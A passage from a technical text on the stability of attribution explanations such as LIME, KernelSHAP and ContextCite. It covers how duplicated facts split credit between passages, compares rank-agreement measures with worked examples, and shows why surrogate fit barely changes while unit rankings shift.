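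The mask columns here are uncorrelated, so checking for correlation between them does not reveal the redundancy. LASSO tends to drop one of two units whose columns are nearly identical, but it keeps both redundant units when their columns are independent. With λ = 0.01 and plenty of masks, each has a reduced weight of about 0.46, and the two swap places in the ranking.

If any one of m copies is enough for an output of 1, each copy has a target weight of 2^−(m−1), so each extra copy halves the weights. R² is m/(2ᵐ − 1).

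| Copies | Weight of each | All weights together | R² | s with 100 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.032 |

With five copies, each weight is only twice its standard error, so an irrelevant unit can easily outrank some of the copies. Only one mask in 32 hides all five, so a run of 32 masks has a 36% chance of containing no such mask. The output then never changes, and every copy gets a weight of zero.

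Removing one copy from the full input has no effect, however important the fact is, so a test that removes one unit at a time would give zero to both A and B. A narrow locality kernel moves LIME's weights towards zero too, because the masks nearest the full input rarely hide both copies. KernelSHAP gives the copies larger weights. Its weights must add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty inputs, so each of m copies gets 1/m, or 0.2 for five copies instead of 0.063. This makes the copies easier to tell from irrelevant units, but they are still tied with one another.

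### Copies in real documents

Long documents often state the same fact in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) took questions about long documents and looked for copies, meaning passages that state the same fact as the one the benchmark marks as the source. In the paper's test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had a copy, and corrections from human reviewers would raise this to 30–33%. Among questions on financial reports, the share was 54%. When a fact had a copy on another page, the top five pages from a standard keyword search included both versions half the time.

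They also tested what happens when one copy of an answer is masked. One question asked for the highest share of voters who had seen "more mudslinging than in past elections". The answer, 92%, was in a chart on page 7, in the text of the same page, and twice more on page 34. When the researchers masked only the marked location and asked again, 76–94% of the correct answers to questions with a copy stayed correct across four models. When they masked every known copy, 20–53% stayed correct, in some cases because the value was still visible in a figure or a logo. Masking only the marked location would therefore often have wrongly suggested that the answer did not depend on the document.

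Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of masks can reveal which copy of a fact the model read, a limit that also affects rankings. Masking one location tests whether the model needs it, and masking every location that contains the fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Masking therefore may not be able to answer a user who asks which of two interchangeable passages was "the" source.

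A further experiment used ContextCite on the text version of the same pages, with a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The units were blocks of text, and each run used 128 masks. For 44 questions whose answer appeared in only one place, the marked block had an average score of 32.8. For 24 questions whose answer also appeared in a copy, the marked block averaged 10.1, but all the blocks that stated the fact scored 30.6 together, because the credit was spread over the copies.

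This is close to what the simple model predicts. With two units and half-and-half masks, the weights always add up to the model's output with both units minus its output with neither, so two interchangeable copies each get half of that difference. A third instead of a half may mean that some facts had several copies, or that the model relied more on a restatement than on the marked block. The scores also depend on answer length, so the comparison between the two sets of questions is rough.

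Splitting the credit also pushed the marked block down the ranking. Its best rank averaged 13.0 for questions with a copy and 2.7 for the others. The 95% interval for the 13.0 average runs from 3.0 to 29.4, so a few very low ranks could account for much of the difference. The scores are better evidence because their intervals are far apart.

The rankings were not very repeatable either. Block scores from 64 masks and from 128 masks had a Spearman correlation of only 0.46, and the Jaccard index of the top three blocks was 0.38, so the two lists typically shared one or two blocks. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues report only averages over questions. The comparison is between two mask budgets rather than two runs with the same budget, and it doesn't separate questions with copies from the rest, so it can't show how much of the instability came from redundancy.

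A model's memory can act as an extra copy of the information in its sources, and no mask can hide it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether attribution scores could reveal where a model's claims came from, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. ContextCite with 64 masks per claim reached 0.507, and removing one source at a time reached 0.541 on the same claims. The paper explains that the model can produce the same value from the remaining sources or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source the claim came from. In the A-or-B example, a model that has memorized the answer returns 1 for every mask, so both units correctly get a weight of zero, even if the model used one of them.

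### Rankings across retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that interchangeable features put a hard limit on rankings, although for a different kind of repetition. It concerns global importance, which is a feature's average effect over a whole dataset, and it compares models that differ because of retraining. It defines three properties of a ranking:

- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts them in that order.
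- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking orders every pair of features and leaves no ties.

Suppose income matters more than debt in one model and less in another. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income above debt. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful when two models disagree in this way.

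If two correlated features play identical roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, swapping them in any model produces an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. Each order is therefore equally likely after retraining. The size of the gap in importance between the two features depends on the type of model. A LASSO model assigns all the importance to one of the features, so the ratio of their importances is infinite. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, an idealized calculation gives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), or 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. The ratios in the paper's experiments at that correlation were much smaller, between 1.3 and 2.5. In random forests, whose trees are independent, the ratio approaches 1.

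The paper's remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages each feature's importance over them. Interchangeable features approach the same average, so DASH reports them as tied, giving up completeness to gain stability. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, related features changed order 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages over 25 models.

DASH put all 40 pairs in order in that comparison, so the result doesn't clearly demonstrate ties. If the features had been exactly interchangeable, their averages would have been too, and either order would have remained equally likely. The lower rate suggests that the finite training data made one feature in most pairs slightly more useful, and that averaging picked up this small difference. Reporting ties requires a cut-off, and the paper suggests treating a pair as tied if the average difference is less than 1.96 standard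 errors. Close pairs can also need many models. In data on breast tumours, one perimeter and one area measurement still changed order 29.8% of the time with averages over 25 models.

The theorem does not limit explanations of one fixed model. Such a model has a single set of target weights, and if no two of them are equal, enough masks will recover their order in nearly every run. Let Δ be the gap between two target weights. With half-and-half masks and independent errors, getting the pair in the right order in 95% of runs takes about

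$$n\approx\frac{22\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

masks. For the two date sentences in the bridge example, this is about 75. If A and B in the simple model had weights that differed by 0.01, it would be nearly 14,000, which is possible in principle but far beyond ContextCite's usual budgets. For an exact tie, Δ is zero and no budget is enough. Exact ties are probably rare in language models, since the position of a sentence can affect how much a model uses it, but at realistic budgets a near-tie behaves the same way.

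*The Attribution Impossibility* also compared the variation from rerunning an explanation method with the variation from retraining the model. Repeated runs of KernelSHAP on a fixed neural network left 11% of 435 feature pairs unstable, and this fell to 4% when the method used 200 instead of 50 background records to fill in hidden features. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable. These figures are for global importance, which averages over many inputs and so cancels some of the sampling error. The explanation of a single prediction would probably vary more between runs.

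### Scoring each unit given the rest

Another response to redundancy is to credit a unit only for what the others don't already provide. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score of this kind called RISE. For each unit Cᵢ and model output T, they compute the conditional mutual information

$$\Delta_i=I(C_i;\,T\mid \text{all other units})$$

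which measures how much Cᵢ reduces uncertainty about the output once everything else is known. They then divide by the total over all units. Adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of the other units unchanged, provided that those units still contribute something of their own.

The drawback is that exact duplicates both score zero, as the paper proves. Sengupta and colleagues introduce the idea with two people who give the same directions to a café, and argue that the first should get the credit and the second almost none. But their formula gives neither person any credit, because each adds nothing to what the other said. A repeated instruction could therefore disappear from the explanation even if it determined the answer.

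The zero scores also depend on the copies always appearing together. If random masks include A and B independently, A still determines the output in the half of cases where B is missing, so each unit scores 0.5 bits and the two remain tied.

In an experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, researchers added duplicates and paraphrases to prompts without changing the answer. The rankings before and after the additions had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 for RISE and 0.81 for a method that removes units. The researchers describe the lower correlation as expected, because RISE is designed to move credit away from copies. RISE split credit among duplicates less than the removal method (an index of 0.50 against 0.73) but more than attention weights (0.29). None of these figures measures agreement between repeated runs on an unchanged prompt.

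In a second test, RISE and a method that removes one unit at a time had identical averages and spreads on both reported measures. This suggests that the two methods' rankings were the same or nearly the same, and removing one unit at a time misses A and B. The paper's appendix extends the score to groups of units. If A and B form a group, the score compares the output with and without the pair, so their joint effect counts again, much as it would if the user had merged the duplicates before masking.

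## How agreement between runs is measured

When two interchangeable sentences swap places, the order of an explanation changes but its weights hardly do. A stability score may record this as a serious disagreement or as almost none, depending on what it compares. Suppose two runs on six units give these weights:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Units 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0 |
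| Run 2 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0 |

No weight changes by more than 0.03, but units 2 and 3 swap ranks. Common measures of agreement give this pair of runs scores from 0.33 to 1.

### Rank correlations

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on ranks instead of weights. Tied units share the average of the places they occupy, so the three zeros all have rank 5, and the two runs have ranks (1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5) and (1, 3, 2, 5, 5, 5). Their correlation is 0.94. Without ties, the calculation simplifies to

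$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where δⱼ is the difference between unit j's two ranks. Because the differences are squared, one unit that falls ten places costs as much as a hundred units that each move by one.

Kendall's τ counts pairs of units instead. A pair is concordant if both runs put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. If C and D are the numbers of such pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied only in run 1 and only in run 2, the two usual versions are

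$$\tau_a=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2},\qquad \tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}}$$

Six units form 15 pairs, of which 11 are concordant, one is discordant, and three are tied because both units are zero in both runs. So τ-a is (11 − 1)/15 = 0.67 and τ-b is (11 − 1)/12 = 0.83. When there are no ties, the two versions are equal and the share of discordant pairs is (1 − τ)/2.

A swap at the bottom of the list lowers τ as much as a swap at the top. *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, by Kumar and Vassilvitskii, argues that changes near the top matter more in search results, and extends Kendall's measure with weights for positions and items. A weighted τ adds up the weights of the pairs instead of counting the pairs. One common choice gives a pair with ranks r and r′ the weight 1/r + 1/r′, which gives the example a score of 0.85. If units 1 and 2 had swapped instead, τ-b would still be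 0.83, but the weighted τ would be 0.73.

### Comparing only the top units

Many users read only the first few units, so agreement can be measured on the top k alone. If two top-k lists share o units, their Jaccard index is o/(2k − o). In the example, it is 1 for k = 1, 1/3 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3.

The order within the lists makes no difference to this index. As Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, point out, two top-10 lists that are exact reverses of each other would count as very close. They adapted Kendall's count to such lists. Their distance covers every pair of units that appear in at least one list and adds a penalty for each:

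- If both lists contain both units, the penalty is 1 when the orders are opposite.
- If one list contains both units and the other only one, the missing unit must rank lower in the second list. The penalty is 1 if the first list has it higher.
- If each list contains a different one of the two, the penalty is 1.
- If one list contains both and the other neither, the second order is unknown. The user sets the penalty, with 0 as the "optimistic" choice and ½ as the "neutral" one.

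For the top two units in the example, the distance is 1, which comes entirely from units 2 and 3. Two lists with no units in common would have a distance of 4 or 5, depending on the penalty in the last case.

Another approach is to compare the lists at every depth. Let Aᵢ be the number of units that the two top-i lists share, divided by i. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, used the plain average of these values, called average overlap, to compare feature rankings from models trained on different splits of the data. In the example, the average overlap for the top three is (1 + ½ + 1)/3 = 0.83. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives the upper depths more weight:

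$$\mathrm{RBO}=p^kA_k+(1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{k}p^{\,i-1}A_i$$

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives more weight to the top of the ranking. In the example, the score is 0.955 for p = 0.9 and 0.875 for p = 0.5. The first term is based on the assumption that the overlap beyond depth k would stay at Aₖ. Some papers leave out this term, and then two identical lists of three units score only 0.27 at p = 0.9.

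### Zeros, signs and the choice of units

A sparse explanation of a long text consists mostly of zeros, so an agreement score depends heavily on whether it includes them. The next table gives agreement scores for the same two runs calculated in three ways: over only the three selected units, over all six units, and over a hypothetical text of 98 units where the other 95 are zero in both runs. Kendall's W and the chance-corrected overlap are explained below.

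| Measure | 3 selected units | 6 units | 98 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.50 | 0.94 | over 0.999 |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Kendall's τ-a | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Weighted τ | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Kendall's W | 0.75 | 0.97 | over 0.999 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2 Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
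| Chance-corrected top-2 overlap | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The rank correlations rise towards 1 because each selected unit forms a concordant pair with every zero. In the long text, 287 of the 288 untied pairs agree, so a τ-b of 0.99 mostly reflects that both runs selected the same three units. τ-a falls instead, because its denominator includes 4,465 pairs of zeros. Even a run compared with itself would have a τ-a of 0.06.

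The treatment of ties can also depend on the software. Many sorting routines leave tied units in their original order, which turns the three pairs of zeros in the six-unit example into agreements and raises τ to 0.87. Breaking the ties at random gives 0.67 on average, the same as τ-a. A unit that enters the support in only one run is tied with the unselected units in one ranking but not in the other. *Partial rankings* (2018) describes a version of Kendall's distance that adds a fixed penalty for each pair tied in only one ranking.

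Restricting the comparison to units with a non-zero weight in at least one run (the union of the supports) removes most of this padding. However, τ can take only a few values when the list is short. With three units, it can only be −1, −⅓, ⅓ or 1. Swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to ⅓, and a random order has a 50% chance of scoring at least ⅓. The union also changes from one pair of runs to the next, so an average over pairs mixes lists of different lengths.

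Whether units are ranked by signed or absolute weight can matter just as much. If unit 2 had weights of −0.30 and −0.28 in the example, a signed ranking would put it last in both runs and the two rankings would be identical. By absolute weight, units 2 and 3 would still swap. In other cases the signed ranking changes more. An irrelevant unit whose weight changes from 0.01 to −0.01 moves from above all the zeros to below them in a signed ranking, but stays just above them in an absolute one. Signed ranks are better for finding which units supported an answer, and absolute ranks for finding which affected it in either direction.

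For top-k measures, the score depends heavily on whether the cut falls between two near-tied units. In the breast tumour example from Zhou, Hooker and Wang, all the runs had the same top two and top three features, but not the same first feature or top four. Reporting only k = 3 would have made these explanations look perfectly stable. Reporting several values of k avoids this, provided that k stays within the support, because the entries beyond it are all zero and their order is arbitrary.

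### Correcting for chance

If two runs ranked six units at random, their top-3 Jaccard index would average 0.37. With 98 units, it would average 0.02. A score of 0.4 would therefore be almost no evidence of agreement for a short text but strong evidence for a long one.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, made correction for chance one of five properties that a stability measure should have:

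1. It is defined for any collection of selected sets, including sets of different sizes.
2. It falls whenever the selection of individual features becomes more variable.
3. Its bounds do not depend on the number of features or on how many are selected.
4. It reaches its maximum only if all the sets are identical.
5. Its expected value is constant if the selection is random.

They checked 15 published measures and found none that had all five, so they proposed a new one. For m runs, let fⱼ be the selection frequency of unit j, and let k̄ be the average number of units selected. The measure is

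$$\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_{j}s_j^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)},\qquad s_j^2=\frac{m}{m-1}f_j(1-f_j)$$

Φ is 1 minus a ratio of two variances. The numerator is the variance across runs in whether a unit is selected, averaged over all units. The denominator is the variance expected if the method selected the same number of units at random. Φ is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones.

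When the six-unit example compares each run's top two units, units 2 and 3 each have a frequency of ½ and a variance of ½. The average variance across all six units is 1/6, the denominator is 2/9, and Φ is 0.25. With three units instead of six, Φ is −0.50, because two random pairs would share 1.33 units on average and these runs share one.

The measure also takes little computation. Nogueira and colleagues proved that the average number of units shared by two runs equals k̄ minus the sum of the sⱼ², so the measure can be calculated from the selection frequencies without comparing every pair of runs. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods*, a study of microbiome data, adopted it in 2020 because it was the only measure with all five properties. The first property matters most for LASSO, whose support varies in size. *An information theoretic approach to quantify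 the stability of feature selection* (2024) treats that property as optional, since many methods return a fixed number of features. Φ covers only which units were selected, so it has to be combined with another measure if their order matters.

### Measures on the weights

Cosine similarity compares the two weight vectors directly:

$$\cos(w,w')=\frac{\sum_j w_jw'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j {w'_j}^2}}$$

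This measure depends mostly on the largest weights, and small changes in order barely affect it. Doubling every weight in one run doesn't change it either.

The variance of each weight across runs shows which weights are unstable. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.007, 0.014 and 0.021 for the three selected units, or 1.4%, 4.9% and 7.2% of their average weights. The average weights of units 2 and 3 are only 0.005 apart, so even these small variations can change their order. Dividing by the average is unreliable for units with weights near zero.

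The variances of units' weights alone do not determine how stable their order is. For example, if two units have weights of 0.30 and 0.28 in one run and 0.34 and 0.32 in the next, they keep their order because their weights rise together. Swapping the second unit's two values makes the order reverse between the runs, although each unit keeps the same average and variance. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, found this flaw in a signal-to-noise ratio that they had considered for explanations of retrained language models. They preferred correlation for comparing settings, but correlation does not change when a constant is added to every weight in a run, so they also plotted the spread of each word's weight.

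Visani and colleagues designed two indices for repeated runs of LIME. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the share of selected units that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. In the six-unit example it is 100%, because both runs select the same three units. The index does not correct for chance. In the paper's credit-risk application, each explanation used 7 of 20 features, so random selection would have given a VSI of 35%.

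The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) concerns the size of the weights:

1. For every run that selects a unit, compute a 95% confidence interval for its weight, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
2. Find the share of pairs of these intervals that overlap.
3. Average the shares over the units.

Visani and colleagues decided against a t-test because LIME's final fit in their setting was a ridge regression, which shrinks the weights by an amount that depends on the samples drawn. The expected weights can therefore differ between two runs, while the t-test assumes they are equal.

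The CSI can be high even when weights vary a lot between runs, because noisier weights also have wider intervals. Two intervals overlap unless the estimates differ by more than 3.92 standard errors. If the standard errors are right, two runs differ by that much only about 0.6% of the time, so the CSI should be about 99% at any mask budget. In the six-unit example, it is 100% for any standard error above 0.008.

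A low CSI usually means that the intervals are too narrow or that the weights depend on which other units the run selected. A narrow kernel can easily make the intervals too narrow, because the paper's standard errors do not account for the loss of effective sample size. If the effective sample size is a tenth of the number of masks, the intervals are about a third of the proper width and the CSI falls to about 62%. The CSI also counts a unit selected in two of ten runs, which gives one pair of intervals, as much as a unit selected in all ten, which gives 45 pairs.

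### How much the choice of measure matters

In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) tested nine similarity measures on LIME explanations of a text classifier. The texts were tweets averaging 11 words and descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29. An algorithm replaced words with close alternatives, one at a time, until the similarity between the new explanation and the original fell below a threshold or no options remained. They made 50 attempts for each combination of measure, threshold and dataset.

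The choice of measure largely determined whether LIME looked fragile. With a threshold of 50% on the symptom descriptions, the attack succeeded in these shares of attempts:

| Measure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kendall's τ, as defined in the study | 100% |
| Jaccard index | 98% |
| Spearman's footrule (the sum of all rank changes) | 92% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 8% |
| Jaccard index weighted by importance | 2% |

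In one case, the algorithm changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a complaint about heartburn. The explanations for the original and altered complaints had a similarity of 0.10 by the study's Kendall measure and 0.90 by the weighted Jaccard index.

Burger and colleagues used a formula for Kendall's τ that counts the positions at which two lists contain different words, whereas the usual τ counts reversed pairs. If the last of six units moves to first place, every position changes, so their measure gives zero similarity. Only 5 of the 15 pairs are reversed, so the usual τ is 0.33. They concluded that τ was useless for this purpose because LIME's own sampling variation was enough to trigger it. That result is a good reason to avoid matching lists position by position, but it provides little evidence about the usual τ.

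The success rates do not apply to repeated runs on an unchanged input, because the search picks the replacement that lowers the similarity most. Since every candidate needs a new LIME explanation, the search probably also tends to pick candidates whose random samples happened to lower the similarity. The differences between measures still apply, because they concern how each measure scores a given pair of lists. The study avoided thresholds near 70% because LIME's ordinary variation came close to that level on some datasets, so a test with altered inputs needs repeated runs on the original input as a baseline.

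The extended version, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025), gives partial credit when a word in one explanation has a synonym in the other. This cut the Jaccard index's success rate from 98% to 8% in the case above. Repeated runs contain the same words, so synonym matching is unnecessary, but a similar adjustment could help with redundant units. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several measures that allow for similar features. It scores all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features. The one measure without a correction for chance differed strongly from all the others.

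In the bridge example, two sentences give the opening year, and an adjusted measure could count a swap between them as near-agreement. That would be reasonable for someone who wants to know which fact the answer depended on, but it would hide the instability from someone who has to cite a sentence.

### From pairs of runs to a single score

With more than two runs, the usual approach is to compute a measure φ for every pair and take the average:

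$$\bar\phi=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\phi(\text{run }a,\text{run }b)$$

Kendall's W summarizes all the rankings at once. Add up each unit's ranks over the m runs, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Without ties,

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(d^3-d)}$$

Each group of t tied units in a run reduces the denominator by m(t³ − t). In the example, the rank totals are 2, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 10, S is 60, and W is 720/744 = 0.97. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used W to compare repeated LIME runs. Because W does not reflect the weights, the paper added a second index based on the variance of each unit's rank divided by its average rank and weighted by importance.

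The scale of W depends on the number of runs, m. Without ties, the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). Unrelated rankings therefore give a W of about 1/m, which is 0.5 for two runs and 0.1 for ten. Converting W to the average correlation makes studies with different numbers of runs comparable.

Bogaert and colleagues saved computation by correlating each explanation with an average explanation instead of with every other one. They left that explanation out of the average so it would not be correlated with itself. These correlations are higher than pairwise ones because averaging removes much of the noise. If runs differ only by independent errors of equal size, a pairwise correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.80 with an average of many runs.

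All of these scores are estimates, and an estimate from only a few runs can be misleading. A confidence interval for a pairwise average is too narrow if it treats the pairs as independent, because many pairs share a run. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and each pair shares a run with 16 others. If the scores of two such pairs have a correlation of c, the true standard error is √(1 + 16c) times the one that assumes independence. That is 2.2 times as large for c = 0.25 and three times as large for c = 0.5, the highest possible value. With 50 runs and c = 0.25, it is five times as large.

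A simple solution is to resample whole runs instead of pairs, by drawing m runs with replacement, recomputing the average, and repeating this many times to see how much the average varies. The average must exclude pairs made up of a run and its duplicate, because they always agree perfectly. For selected sets, Nogueira and colleagues provide confidence intervals for Φ and a test for comparing two methods.

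### Attribution separability and k-stability

The measures so far compare finished lists. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* instead estimates a distribution for each unit's weight from repeated runs and asks how far these distributions overlap. For two units with densities p and q, their separation is

$$D(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)\,dx}{\int\max(p,q)\,dx}$$

Separation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The units are ranked by average weight, and the k-stability of the explanation is the largest k for which every pair of units in the top k has a separation of at least 0.9.

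If both weights are normally distributed with standard error s and their averages differ by Δ, the separation is

$$D=2-\frac{1}{\Phi(\Delta/2s)}$$

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. Reaching 0.9 takes a gap of about 2.67s, at which two independent weights would come out in the wrong order in about 3% of runs. The two date sentences in the bridge example would need about 100 masks.

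k-stability does not guarantee that the top k units stay the same. Suppose the six-unit example has target weights equal to the averages of the two runs, with s = 0.02. Unit 1 is far above unit 3, so the top two units are well separated from each other and k is 2. But unit 2 is only 0.005 behind unit 3 and would take second place in a large share of runs. The definition compares units only within the top k and never with the next one down. It also makes every explanation at least 1-stable, since a single unit has nothing to be compared with.

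The paper's appendix fixes this with a version for groups that requires every unit in the top k to be separated from every unit outside it. In the example, the top one and the top three would pass, but the top two would fail. The same pattern appeared in the paper's customer churn data, where the top six features formed a separate group in about 60% of LIME's explanations but the top four did so in only about 30%.

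The experiments covered four tabular datasets, with 50 runs on each of 50 instances. For a random forest trained on heart-disease data, SHAP's k-stability was at least as high as LIME's on 74% of the instances, and LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's on 36%. The separation values changed little with the number of runs, although on one dataset they were too high when computed from five runs.

Like the other measures, k-stability does not test faithfulness. The paper notes that two units with equal averages can count as separated if one varies much more than the other. At the 0.9 threshold, one standard deviation would have to be about 11 times the other, which is unlikely with half-and-half masks because they give all the weights about the same standard error. Correlated errors are a more practical concern because the method estimates each unit's distribution separately. If two noisy weights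 rise and fall together, the method can reject their order even though it never changes.

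## Why rankings change when faithfulness scores barely do

Two runs can produce surrogates that predict the model's output almost equally well but rank the units differently. Each run's weights differ from the target weights by small random errors. The surrogate's prediction error grows with the squares of these errors, so they affect it little, but they can still reorder units whose target weights differ by similarly small amounts.

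### What an error in the weights costs

Let w be the target weights, ŵ the estimates from one run, and eⱼ = ŵⱼ − wⱼ the error for unit j. On a fresh mask, the run's surrogate misses the model's output by r − Σ eⱼcⱼ, where r is the residual of the best surrogate and cⱼ is +½ or −½. Squaring this and averaging over all masks gives σ², a cross term, and a term that contains only the weight errors. The cross term is zero because the residual of the best surrogate has no correlation with any unit. The surrogate's extra error is therefore

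$$(\hat w-w)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat w-w)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the mask columns. Half-and-half masks give it ¼ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the extra error is a quarter of the sum of the eⱼ². Each eⱼ² averages s², the squared standard error of a weight, and the average extra error is

$$\frac{d\,s^2}{4}=\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

An error in the constant adds another σ²/n, which the rest of this derivation omits. The error surface is flat near the best weights, like the bottom of a bowl, so halving a weight's error cuts its contribution to the overall error to a quarter.

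Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that the average extra error is about σ²d/n for a wide class of regressions, including ones where the linear formula is wrong. Strictly speaking, the theorem excludes masks of zeros and ones, because a run might by chance always hide two units together, and the regression could not then separate their effects. With ten units and 100 masks, the probability of this is below 10⁻²⁷.

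Dividing by the variance of the model's output turns these errors into R². If R*² is the value for the best surrogate, and the weight errors are independent and roughly normal, then

$$\text{average loss in }R^2\approx(1-R_*^2)\,\frac{d}{n},\qquad\text{standard deviation across runs}\approx(1-R_*^2)\,\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{n}$$

Other scores based on squared error behave the same way. Infidelity, for example, is the mean squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a generalized least-squares solution minimizes infidelity, so this score also has a flat optimum.

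### How often two units trade places

Now take two units whose target weights are Δ apart. If their errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of √2 s. The run reverses their order with probability

$$q=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)$$

and two runs disagree about the pair with probability 2q(1 − q), since one run must reverse it and the other must not. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use the same near-normal picture for a large class of importance scores, including LIME and SHAP. They also assume independent errors, and found their tests for rankings somewhat conservative where the scores were mildly correlated.

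When two units' mask columns are correlated, the split of credit between them becomes noisier, but the average extra error stays at dσ²/n because predictions on masks with the same correlation hardly depend on that split. With σ = 0.1 and 100 masks, two units 0.02 apart come out in different orders in 36% of pairs of runs when their columns are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, this rises to 48%, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

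### Ten units and 100 masks

Suppose ten units have target weights of 0.27, 0.25, 0.23 and so on down to 0.09, the residual standard deviation σ is 0.1, and each run uses 100 masks. The weights add up to 1.8, so the output is a logit or another unbounded score. The units account for a variance of 0.09 and the residual for 0.01, so the best surrogate has an R² of 0.90.

The standard error s is 0.02, as large as the gap between neighbouring weights. An error of that size in one weight adds 0.0001 to the squared error, which lowers R² by 0.001. All ten errors together lower R² by about 0.01, so a typical run has an R² of about 0.89, with a standard deviation of about 0.0045 across runs. The two surrogates' predictions for the same masks would have a correlation of about 0.99, so LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, should hardly change either.

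The rankings are less stable. Neighbouring units change order in 36% of pairs of runs, and units two places apart in 14%. On average, two runs differ on the order of 4.7 of the 45 pairs of units, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.79. They have the same top unit only about 58% of the time. Using 400 masks would reduce the rate at which neighbouring units change order from 36% to 14%, but R² would rise by less than 0.01, so someone who watched only R² might conclude that the extra masks were a waste.

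R² depends on the sum of the squared weights, not on their spacing, so it does not determine τ. The next table compares three sets of ten weights with the same sum of squares, fitted by least squares without a penalty.

| Target weights | Typical R² | Spread of R² across runs | Average τ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.60, nine of zero | 0.89 | 0.0045 | 0.20 |
| 0.27 down to 0.09 in equal steps | 0.89 | 0.0045 | 0.79 |
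| 0.32 down to zero in equal steps | 0.89 | 0.0045 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the important unit always comes first and the other nine are in random order. In the third row, the weights are equally spaced, as far apart as ten non-negative weights can be at this R². Rankings can therefore be fairly stable too, if the gaps between weights are large compared with s. In real explanations, too, a higher R² doesn't always come with more stable rankings. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, the Quickshift segmentation had a higher R² than SLIC, another superpixel algorithm (0.39 against 0.22), but a lower Spearman correlation between runs (0.43 against 0.79).

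Statisticians knew about the flat optimum before LIME. Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, showed that with three or more predictors, any set of weights slightly worse than the best belongs to an infinite family of sets with exactly the same R². UCLA OARC's *How can I generate fungible regression weights* works through an example that predicts writing scores from reading, maths and science scores for 200 students. The best standardized weights are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.21, so maths comes first, and R² is 0.467. Lowering R² by 0.005 allows weights of 0.35, 0.26 and 0.17, which put reading first, or 0.21, 0.27 and 0.30, which put science first. A program constructed these alternatives to lie at a chosen distance from the optimum, so they show how flat the surface is. How far a run is likely to move from the optimum depends on s.

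### Why deletion and insertion scores move so little

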